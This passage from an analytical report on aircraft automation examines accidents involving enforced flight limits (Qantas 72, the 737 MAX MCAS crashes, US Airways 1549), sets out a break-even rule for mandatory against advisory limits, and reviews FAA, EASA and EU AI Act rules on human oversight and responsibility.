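This was close to the double failure that Airbus had rated at less than one in a billion hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus told the ATSB that it had identified the same possibility earlier for the A320 family, which includes the A321. The A330/A340 estimate came from the air data units' failure rates, which may be a poor guide to the risk of ice in the sensors that feed them. After the Lufthansa flight, the European regulator issued an emergency directive about blocked sensors, quoted in the forum post *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*.

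### The 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack, where certification rules require the control column to keep getting harder to pull. MCAS was not strictly a safety limit, because a pilot could still stall the aircraft. But it moved the tail without the pilot's approval in response to a sensor reading, so it could fail in the same way as an enforced limit.

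When the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go if the reading was still high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers that alternated control of MCAS. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the computer in charge had access to the other side's data but was not designed to use it, so one bad sensor could trigger MCAS.

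On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, found that the aircraft had a faulty sensor. The crew of the previous flight had similar trouble but did not fully record the defect, and nobody repaired it. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

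Two cut-out switches in the cockpit disconnected the electric trim, which also stopped MCAS. The crew of the previous flight used them and landed safely, but the crew of the accident flight did not use them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that this assumption was wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly, a case Boeing had not examined. Boeing classed a false activation as "major". On the European scale the ATSB describes, a major failure may injure people, while one that could kill them belongs in a higher category and must be much rarer.

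An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (EAIB, 2019), an angle-of-attack reading became false shortly after take-off, and the captain's stick shaker ran for almost the whole flight. The crew used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim about half a minute after MCAS first acted. By then the stabiliser was badly out of position, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads prevented them from turning the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

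The investigators agree that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash but disagree about other causes. The NTSB says that something, most likely a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane, and complains that Ethiopia's final report left out its evidence. It adds that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of the aircraft four months before the crash. BEA (2023), the French investigator, wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS acted. Any crew mistakes would weaken the case for relying on a cut-out, because the crew had to choose the right switches quickly while a false stall warning shook the control column.

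The stick shaker shows that a bad sensor can corrupt advice as well as enforcement. A crew can keep flying with a shaking column, but the MAX's crews had to keep undoing what MCAS did. MCAS was also much more dangerous than the protection on Flight 72 because it could move the tail a little further each time it activated, as long as the sensor reading stayed high. The A330's computers could command only a limited amount of elevator, and their own checks disabled part of the protection after two dives.

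### US Airways Flight 1549

Enforced limits can also get in the way when every sensor works. On 15 January 2009, an A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (NTSB, 2010) is the official account, and the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* quotes its findings on the flight controls.

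The protection let the captain pull the stick all the way back without stalling. That was valuable in a slow glide just above the water, when he was busy with other things and a stall would have dropped the aircraft into the river. But Airbus's simulation indicated that the software had weakened his nose-up commands in the last 50 feet. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° below the maximum of 17.5° for its weight and configuration.

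Using the extra angle might have softened the impact. As a rough estimate that ignores the extra drag, if the angle had given a fifth more lift for one second, it would have cut the sink rate by about 6 feet per second. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* goes further, saying that the protection "inhibited the flare", the final raising of the nose before touchdown. The NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach pilots how the protection can affect the aircraft's response.

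It is unclear whether the captain would have done better without the protection. A pilot with full control could have used the last 3.5°, but would have had to find the limit by feel. Going past it at 30 feet would have been worse than stopping short. The evidence is stronger for changing how the software behaves close to the ground than for removing the limit.

### When the model or the map is wrong

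Designers usually set a limit short of the point where danger begins, because their model of the aircraft is imperfect. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), a speaker recalls how his team chose the F-16's maximum angle of attack. Flight tests showed that the aircraft lost its natural tendency to point into the wind at about 29°, so the team set a conservative limit of 25.2° in 1g flight. The margin reduces the risk of losing control, but the pilot loses almost 4° that would usually be safe. Such a limit is slightly wrong most of the time by design, though this hardly matters unless the pilot needs those last few degrees.

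An enforced limit can also be wrong because its map is wrong. A no-fly zone drawn too wide will block lawful flights, as DJI's locks could, until somebody corrects it. If the map leaves out a new mast, a system that relies on the map will not steer aircraft away from it. Such errors are easier to find than a pair of badly timed spikes because they recur in the same place, but voting can't detect them, since three computers with the same map will all make the same mistake.

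The same problem can affect run-time assurance. If the monitor and the software it checks both rely on one satellite receiver, a false position could lead the software to fly the aircraft through a geofence while the monitor calculates that the aircraft is still inside. A monitor with its own sensors would be safer but would add weight and cost to a small drone.

### A break-even rule

Whether a limit should be mandatory or advisory depends on the share of activations in which the danger is real (r), the chance that a human follows advice in time (c), and the chance that a false activation without an override ends in an accident (q).

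An advisory constraint loses an aircraft when the danger is real and the human doesn't respond in time, which happens in r(1 − c) of activations. A mandatory constraint loses one when the danger is false and the intervention causes an accident, which happens in (1 − r)q of them. Enforcement is therefore better when

r(1 − c) > (1 − r)q

The two cases in the table are invented. The first resembles ground avoidance in a fast dive, where most activations are real and many pilots respond too late. The second resembles a slowly developing danger monitored by a poor sensor, where almost every activation is false and crews nearly always respond in time when the danger is real.

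| | Fast dive | Slow danger, poor sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activations that are real (r) | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Chance that advice is followed in time (c) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a false activation ends in an accident (q) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Losses per activation with advice | 0.36 | 0.0005 |
| Losses per activation with enforcement | 0.005 | 0.099 |

Enforcement causes 72 times fewer losses in the first case and 198 times more in the second. Rearranging the rule shows that enforcement causes fewer losses when r, the limit's reliability, is greater than q/(q + 1 − c). This threshold is only 11% in the first case, so the system could be wrong eight times out of nine and still be worth enforcing. In the second case it is 67%, so sensors would have to be far better to reverse the result.

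The rule assumes that enforcement always works when the danger is real and that humans always reject false advice. Neither is true. Suppose enforcement prevents only a share e of real accidents, humans follow a share f of false advice, and following it is as dangerous as a false automatic manoeuvre. Enforcement then wins when

r(e − c) > (1 − r)q(1 − f)

If e is lower than c, enforcement can't do better than advice, because people respond to the danger better than the machine does. But if people believe most false advice, advice loses much of its advantage. A crew that pushed the nose down at every stall warning on Flight 72 would have dived repeatedly even if the computers had not intervened.

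The rule also treats all losses as equal. Flight 72 injured many people but killed nobody, whereas flying a working airliner into a mountain usually kills everyone on board. A designer could account for this by multiplying each side by the average harm from that kind of accident.

An override lowers q if people can find it and use it in time. The MAX's cut-out switches lowered q less than Boeing expected. An override can also lower e, because some people will cancel an intervention they need.

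For the A330, events per flight hour are easier to work with than shares of activations. Suppose crews would respond in time to 90% of real stall warnings and a false dive had a 10% chance of destroying the aircraft, which is probably too pessimistic given the ATSB's view. One false dive in 28 million hours would then cancel out the benefit of one real activation over the same period. Even if false dives happened once every five million hours, about six real activations in 28 million hours would offset them. The protection probably acts on real dangers more often than that, but the ATSB's report does not count those cases.

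The values of q and c differ for aircraft without pilots on board. A false dive on a cargo drone would injure nobody on board, so q may be lower in terms of injuries. A remote pilot is likely to respond later, which lowers c. Both changes favour enforcement. But a fault like Lufthansa's could last longer with no crew to hold the stick back, which would raise q again unless the software can detect frozen sensors by itself.

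### Accidents that did not happen

A fair count would compare these accidents with those that enforced limits prevented, but prevented accidents leave very little evidence. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes one exception. On 20 July 2012, an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing, and its angle-of-attack protection activated. The aircraft landed undamaged.

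The crew on that flight might have avoided an accident without the protection, by noticing the low speed a few seconds later or responding to a stall warning. Suppose an airline records 100 real activations. The protection saved five aircraft if crews would have recovered from 95 of them anyway, but only one if they would have recovered from 99, and the records would look the same in both cases.

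The protection may also change how people fly. A pilot who trusts it might watch the speed less carefully, so some of the 100 activations might not have happened without it. Comparing fleets avoids having to judge each flight, but it has the same problem as Airbus's 89% figure, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. The evidence is clearer when the pilot was unconscious, as in the F-16 that Auto GCAS saved in May 2016.

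People miss false activations too, though probably less often when the activations are serious. The air data unit that failed on Flight 72 had failed the same way on that aircraft in September 2006. That time, it produced false stall warnings for half an hour but did not affect the flight path. The crew switched it off, engineers tested it and found nothing wrong, and nobody investigated further. The ATSB thought that was reasonable at the time. It also found that airlines' fault records generally did not identify the individual unit involved, so it was easy to miss that a unit's fault had recurred months later on another aircraft.

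Software pilots could make prevented accidents easier to count. After each activation, engineers could load the recorded flight into a simulator, switch the limit off and run the same software from the same moment to see whether the aircraft would have crashed. They can't do this with a human crew, who would know what was coming. The result would still depend on how well the simulator represents the aircraft. Engineers would also need to build the simulator separately from the model the limit relies on, because otherwise both could contain the same error.

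## What human-in-the-loop rules require

The law may require a role for a human even when the evidence supports an enforced limit. People use "human in the loop" for quite different legal requirements. A rule may require a human to approve each action before the aircraft takes it, to supervise the aircraft while it acts, or to have a means of overriding it. Some rules require only that a particular person or company be responsible for the flight. American and European aviation rules mostly require a responsible person and some ability to intervene. They don't generally require a human to approve each action in advance, which is the strict meaning of "in the loop".

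### Final authority in the United States

The basic American rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", and must send the FAA a written report if asked.

This rule makes one person responsible for a flight and gives that person's decisions priority over those of the other people involved. It doesn't require the aircraft to follow every movement of the stick. An Airbus that limits the load factor to 2.5g therefore doesn't breach it, and the FAA has approved hard limits, such as the one on the Embraer jet, while the rule was in force.

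The pilot's emergency power to deviate from the rules has a similar gap. Suppose a pilot with smoke in the cabin needs to descend below a legal minimum altitude. The law permits the descent, but an aircraft with a hard floor at that altitude would prevent it. Section 91.3 doesn't prohibit designers from building such an aircraft, so any protection for the pilot has to come from the certification rules.

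Part 107, the rule for small drones, goes further. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* dates the rule to 2016 and gives its weight limit as 55 pounds. The remote pilot in command is again directly responsible and has final authority, but must also have "the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the regulations. This amounts to a loose means of override. The remote pilot need not be able to steer by hand, because FAA guidance accepts commands such as climbing, landing at once or returning home.

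Part 107 is stricter about unlicensed people than about autopilots. If someone without a licence is at the controls, the remote pilot in command must be able to take direct control immediately, but if an autopilot is flying the same route, the remote pilot only has to be able to redirect it.

Part 107 also requires supervision. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that, with limited exceptions, a person must be able to see the drone. One person may not fly several drones at once without a waiver. Before take-off, the remote pilot must make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control.

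A hard limit can conflict with the emergency power in Part 107 as well. Suppose a drone is at 390 feet when a helicopter approaches slightly below it, and the quickest escape is to climb. The remote pilot may legally exceed 400 feet to avoid a collision, but a hard ceiling there would stop the climb. DJI's ceiling of 1,640 feet leaves plenty of room to climb. A designer can avoid most such conflicts by warning at the legal limit and enforcing a looser one, although this would also let careless pilots break the law by a larger margin.

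### Part 108 and the missing pilot

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, such as delivering parcels 20 kilometres away. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* describes the proposed regulations as performance-based, meaning they set the required results and leave the design to the manufacturer. The rule would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, and flying at up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). Smaller or less risky operators would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

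Under the proposal, no individual would have the role of Part 107's remote pilot in command. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the operator's flights as a whole, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. The coordinators would instruct the drones through simplified controls instead of flying them by hand, and the drones would have to stay inside the FAA-approved area. Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline* calls human involvement under the framework "more supervisory than tactical" and describes a shift from individual responsibility towards assurance of the whole system.

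The proposed Part 108 would shift many of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the operator's duties, which include training programmes, detailed records, cybersecurity measures, and staff who are qualified and fit for duty. The rule would therefore require supervision, a responsible organisation, and a restricted form of override.

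The range of commands available to a coordinator could matter a lot when an enforced limit is wrong. Suppose a drone's position estimate is wrong, and it is turning away from a boundary that it isn't near. A coordinator who can tell it to hover or choose another waypoint may be able to fix the problem. One who can only tell it to land might put it down on a road. Simplified controls make it harder for a coordinator to crash a working drone by mistake, but they also leave fewer ways to recover a drone that has lost track of its position.

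AVweb reports that the proposal would also sometimes require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to give way to Part 108 drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and those over the most densely populated areas. To give way, a pilot must first see the drone, and small drones are hard to see from a cockpit. The proposal would in effect move part of the work of avoiding collisions from the drone's supervisor to the pilots of other aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal. The US Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

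Part 108 is not yet in force. DLA Piper calculated that an executive order required a final rule by 2 April 2026, a date the FAA missed. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, but that its contents were not public. AVweb still described it as under review, with a congressional deadline of 7 December 2026. The final version could give coordinators more control than the proposal did, or less.

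### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) describes how the agency plans to approach automation on all aircraft, from airliners to drones. It sets out principles and terms and, unlike Part 107, is not binding on pilots. The FAA argues that designers automate particular tasks, not whole aircraft, and that terms like "autonomous aircraft" are too broad to attach requirements to. The framework sorts each automated task into one of four categories.

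| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

Suppose the task is to keep an aircraft above the 150-metre floor from the earlier example. A ground warning is assistive, because only the pilot can pull up. A soft limit is also assistive, because it makes it harder to push the nose down but can't fly the recovery.

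A recovery with an override is supervised if the design relies on the pilot to catch its mistakes, and alternative if it doesn't. The F-16's Auto GCAS has to save an unconscious pilot, so it is best described as alternative. The civil version that LeClair and colleagues studied is similar when it works, but their safety case relies on the pilot to disconnect it after a faulty activation, so it is supervised for that failure. A designer who claims the safety benefits of both categories should have to meet the requirements of both.

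A hard limit, such as an altitude floor, is difficult to classify under human-in-the-loop rules. The pilot can keep the aircraft above the floor by flying properly, so the limit is not the only safeguard. But the pilot can't stop the system from enforcing the floor when its height data is wrong. The FAA requires autonomous systems to handle every possible condition because nobody can intervene if they don't, and the same reason applies to a hard limit.

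The difficulty is that the categories record whether the pilot can do the task, not whether the pilot can stop the automation from doing it. On Qantas Flight 72, the captain was able to fly the A330 level, but for 1.8 seconds he could not stop the computers from pitching it down. Treating a hard limit as autonomous would be more cautious, but it would also be a very hard standard to meet, since Airbus's protections drop out after some combinations of failures and so don't cover every condition.

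### European drone rules

The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone following a programmed route is therefore not autonomous if its pilot can change the route. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a lost radio link does not by itself make an operation autonomous.

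The EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot's role in automatic flight as monitoring the drone's course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". The pilot must therefore supervise the flight and have a means of overriding the automation.

It is less clear how the definition applies to a hard geofence, which lets the pilot change course at any time except to cross the boundary. The flight is probably not autonomous, because the pilot can still intervene in everything else, and the EU's product rules allow such locks. A drone that ignored all commands for a minute while flying itself away from a boundary would be much closer to autonomous operation.

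European law does not ban autonomous operations outright. For riskier flights that need authorisation, the operator must either designate a remote pilot or, if the operation is autonomous, assign the remote pilot's tasks and responsibilities to someone. The law can therefore allow a flight without a human override, but it still requires someone to be responsible.

### EASA's levels of authority

The second issue of EASA's AI concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out a more detailed scheme for systems that use machine learning. The scheme sorts these systems into levels by how much authority the human user keeps. The paper is non-binding guidance on what EASA expects to require.

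| Level | What the system does | User's authority | What the user can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Nothing to override, because the user decides |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose an action | Full | Nothing to override, because the user decides |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Every decision and action |
| 2B | Makes some decisions fairly independently | Partial | Every action |
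| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user to problems | Limited | Selected decisions, when safety or security requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Nothing |

At Level 2A, for example, a pilot could abandon a landing after the system had decided to continue. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* describes another EASA example, in which the flight crew monitor the system and can disconnect it at any time. In EASA's Level 3A example, a person supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

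Level 2 strictly requires an override that works every time. A machine-learning system that enforces a hard limit therefore can't qualify, however closely the crew watches it. It would have to be Level 3, for which EASA has so far published only draft guidance.

EASA applies its levels only to systems that contain machine learning. Airbus's existing envelope limits and the F-16's Auto GCAS use conventional software, so they have no level. In the planned Have Leash test, the neural network would have a level, but the filter that corrects its commands probably would not if it is conventional software. A designer can therefore give conventional software an authority over the human that EASA would not yet accept for a neural network. This is defensible because engineers can check a simple filter far more thoroughly than a neural network, but it means the levels don't measure human control over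 the whole aircraft.

The FAA and EASA also disagree about how finely to divide a system. The FAA may break a large task such as navigation into smaller ones and categorize each separately. EASA warns against dividing a system into small functions, because this can lead to a higher level than the human's role justifies. EASA gives the whole system the highest level of any of its parts. Suppose one machine-learning system suggests diversions to the pilot and also makes last-second turns that the pilot can't cancel. The FAA would class the suggestions as assistive and the turns perhaps as autonomous, while EASA would class the whole system as Level 3.

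EASA also will not initially accept most machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. This restriction applies even if the pilot can reliably disconnect the component, so a neural network that could push an airliner into a fatal dive would still be unacceptable.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and that regulators should avoid granting AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is closer to an approval rule than anything EASA has proposed, and it would exclude Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions itself.

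The pilots' rule, applied literally, would also exclude a machine-learning version of Auto GCAS, since an unconscious pilot can't decide. The association bases its position on the current maturity of the technology, so it might accept such a system later. But it makes no exception for a pilot who can't respond, which is the strongest case for automatic action.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules in stages. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the scope of the work and lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including both of the main drone regulations.

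In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 and considers operations with the human off-site or absent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050.

### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

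Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the system, they should be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The article does not require a human to approve every output.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft safety systems, because the Act largely exempts products that the EU's main aviation law already covers. Article 108 amends that law to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the first step in writing those aviation rules.

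When a drone manufacturer designs collision avoidance software, it is bound by the aviation rules the Commission adopts, not directly by Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes those rules, but it has some room to adapt it.

A sensible aviation version of Article 14 would have to specify what the aircraft does after a human interrupts it, because few aircraft can simply stop. A small multirotor can hover for as long as its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing drone can circle. An airliner can reach a safe state only by landing, and pressing a stop button halfway through an automatic pull-up could be the most dangerous thing a pilot could do.

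EASA's draft on Level 3 seems to use this flexibility. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, EASA suggests two forms of oversight meant to satisfy Article 14. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates a watchful human.

Delegated oversight resembles the run-time monitor described earlier, but it is hard to call it human oversight. Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons", and a second computer is not a natural person, even if it imitates one well. The Commission may decide that taking Article 14 into account permits a computer to fill this role, but the rule would then no longer guarantee that a human could intervene.

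### A tool or a member of the team

The FAA advises designers not to use words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because "automation is a tool, not a person". It worries that treating software as a colleague misleads pilots about what the software can do. EASA, by contrast, calls Level 1 "assistance to human" and Level 2 "human-AI teaming". It described teaming as a "groundbreaking concept" when it published the second issue of its paper (EASA, 2024).

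Part of this disagreement is only about wording. EASA admits that AI systems have no awareness of a situation, only a representation of it, and says it uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. The FAA would presumably see this phrase as an example of the problem. A pilot who hears that the system shares their awareness may assume it has noticed the thunderstorm ahead, when it may have no sensor that can detect one.

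The vocabulary also reflects a difference in design. At Level 2A, EASA expects a fixed division of tasks, much like that between a pilot and an autopilot. At Level 2B, the human and the system can reassign tasks during the flight. In EASA's example, the system manages speed during a descent with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. The human and the system need to communicate well, or each may assume that the other is handling a task.

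EASA's model assigns each task to either the human or the system at any one time. This is a poor fit for shared control near a limit. The Guardrails software on the X-62A could give the pilot two-thirds of the control over pitch and the backup manoeuvre one-third. The model does not apply to Guardrails, which contains no machine learning. The designers of a machine-learning version would have to describe steering and staying above the floor as separate tasks, even though the pilot would feel a single response to the stick.

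The FAA's advice seems better for naming the system, but EASA's paper is more useful for dividing tasks between people and software. A designer could follow both by specifying which tasks pass to the software, and when, without calling it a teammate.

### Whether a mandatory limit breaks the rule

The requirements of a human-in-the-loop rule determine whether it permits mandatory limits and whether an override button satisfies it. Opponents of enforcement sometimes treat mandatory limits as incompatible with keeping a human in the loop, while manufacturers may be tempted to claim that adding an override button is enough.

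| The rule requires | Does a hard limit comply? | Does an automatic recovery with an override comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | No | No, because the aircraft acts first |
| Supervision | Yes, if the human can follow what the system is doing | Yes, if somebody is actually watching |
| A means of override | No, at least near the limit | Yes, if the human can use it in time |
| A responsible person | Yes | Yes |

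Mandatory limits therefore violate rules that require human approval, and would violate the pilots' association's position if regulators made it a rule. They do not violate 91.3, which requires only a responsible person with authority.

Hard limits are partly compatible with Part 107. The remote pilot must be able to direct the drone to ensure it complies with the regulations, and a geofence that keeps it out of forbidden airspace helps with that. The geofence conflicts with this requirement only if it malfunctions or blocks an escape. Hard limits conflict most clearly with EASA's Level 2, which requires that the human always be able to intervene in the system's actions.

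"At any time" should be read as allowing brief delays, because no automatic action could qualify if it allowed none. A remote pilot's command always takes a moment to travel over the radio link, and even a fly-by-wire airliner needs a fraction of a second to respond to the stick. The length of the lockout has to matter. Two seconds without control at 37,000 feet injured many people but left ample height to recover, while two seconds at 200 feet could be fatal. A rule that set a maximum lockout for each phase of flight would be easier to apply than one that refers only to the human's ability to intervene.

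### Why an override button is not enough

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants a "clear and workable human role", which includes training, alerts, an override and a way to recover. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

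Under the FAA's framework, too, designers must decide what the pilot will do and make sure that a qualified pilot can do it. The FAA adds that traditional methods of assessing failures don't account for how widely pilots' behaviour varies. In its safety analysis for MCAS, for example, Boeing assumed that every crew would respond within three seconds.

An override works only if the operator's command reaches the aircraft in time, after any delay on the radio link. Suppose a delivery drone misreads its map and begins an automatic turn that will take it into a power line in eight seconds. The radio link takes one second each way, the operator needs five seconds to notice and judge the problem, and entering the command takes two. The command arrives after nine seconds, one second after the drone hits the line. If the designers had made the turn gentler, so that the drone reached the line after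 16 seconds, the command would have arrived with seven seconds to spare. An inspector who looked only at the control panel could not distinguish the two designs.

Even with enough time, people may not know that they need to override the system, as happened in the Georgia Tech experiment. They may also lack practice, because they may need to override it only once in a career. The FAA notes that pilots become less proficient at tasks they seldom perform.

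Regulators could test whether a human override is workable by putting trained operators in a simulator with a realistic workload, introducing a false intervention without warning, and recording how many operators overrode it before the deadline. They would also need to include genuine emergencies and count how often operators cancelled a recovery they needed. A design in which 95% of operators cancelled false interventions but 30% also cancelled real ones might be worse than having no override. Neither EASA's conference paper nor the FAA's framework sets a pass mark for such a test, so whether an override is workable remains a matter of judgement.

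### Who answers when nobody can intervene

A person can be responsible for a flight without being able to change its course. This happens on a crewed aircraft whenever a hard limit acts wrongly, and it could happen on every flight of a Level 3B aircraft.

The FAA's framework divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the pilot. The manufacturer must design a system that performs its intended function and is safe for the way pilots can be expected to behave. The pilot must conduct the flight safely "given the aircraft systems and the actual operating environment", and must manage unforeseen events with whatever capabilities are available.

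The framework also states that the pilot may find it difficult or impossible to manage such surprises once a task becomes autonomous. It doesn't explain how far the pilot remains responsible in that case, although Pritchett pointed out that the pilot in command can't delegate legal responsibility.

EASA has not settled who is responsible either. At Level 2, the user remains accountable, which is reasonable if the user can override everything. At Level 3, EASA says that passing authority to the system will need special consideration. Its 2026 conference paper still lists questions for regulators to ask applicants, including who remains responsible under advanced automation.

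One way to make sense of responsibility without control is to ask what each person could have decided earlier. Suppose a delivery drone hits a mast in three different ways:

- The drone warned its supervisor a minute beforehand, and the supervisor, who had nothing else to do, ignored the alert.
- The alert came at the same time, but the supervisor was dealing with emergencies on two other drones because the company had given one person 20 to watch.
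- The drone gave no alert, because its map left out the mast.

In the first case, the supervisor is clearly at fault. In the second, the company made the key decision when it set the workload. In the third, whoever supplied the map or failed to check it is at fault, unless the operator had reason to know about the mast. A law that names only the remote pilot would hold the pilot responsible in all three cases. The FAA's framework partly addresses this by requiring a system integrator to take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and outside services.

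Under Part 107, too, some responsibility arises before the flight, because the remote pilot must consider what the drone would do if it went out of control. A pilot who launches over a crowded beach has made a bad decision even if a later software fault makes intervention impossible. Blanks and colleagues similarly suggest that setting the aircraft's behaviour before take-off might count as exercising authority. But this reasoning applies only to risks the pilot could have known about. A remote pilot who chose an empty field and a drone with a good record could not have predicted a pair of badly timed sensor spikes.

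Part 108, as proposed, would make the operating company responsible for more. The company chooses the aircraft, the routes and the number of staff, so it can prevent accidents that a supervisor can't. But responsibility could spread so widely within the company that nobody feels it. Naming an operations supervisor addresses this only if that person can ground the fleet or hire more coordinators, and otherwise just gives the company a more senior employee to blame.

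The pilots' association would keep both the decisions and the ultimate responsibility with the human operator. That is fair to pilots, but it rules out automatic action in emergencies that develop too fast for a human to respond. The alternative is to accept automatic action and make the organisation that designed or approved the limit responsible for it. Manufacturers will probably resist this because they would be answerable for thousands of flights they don't supervise, but they would also have a strong reason to find out how often their limits act wrongly.

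All of these arrangements need good records. EASA already expects machine-learning systems to record data for accident investigations. An aircraft that enforces limits should record every command it refused or changed, and when each alert reached a human. Without these records, an investigator could not tell a supervisor who did nothing from one whose command the aircraft had rejected.
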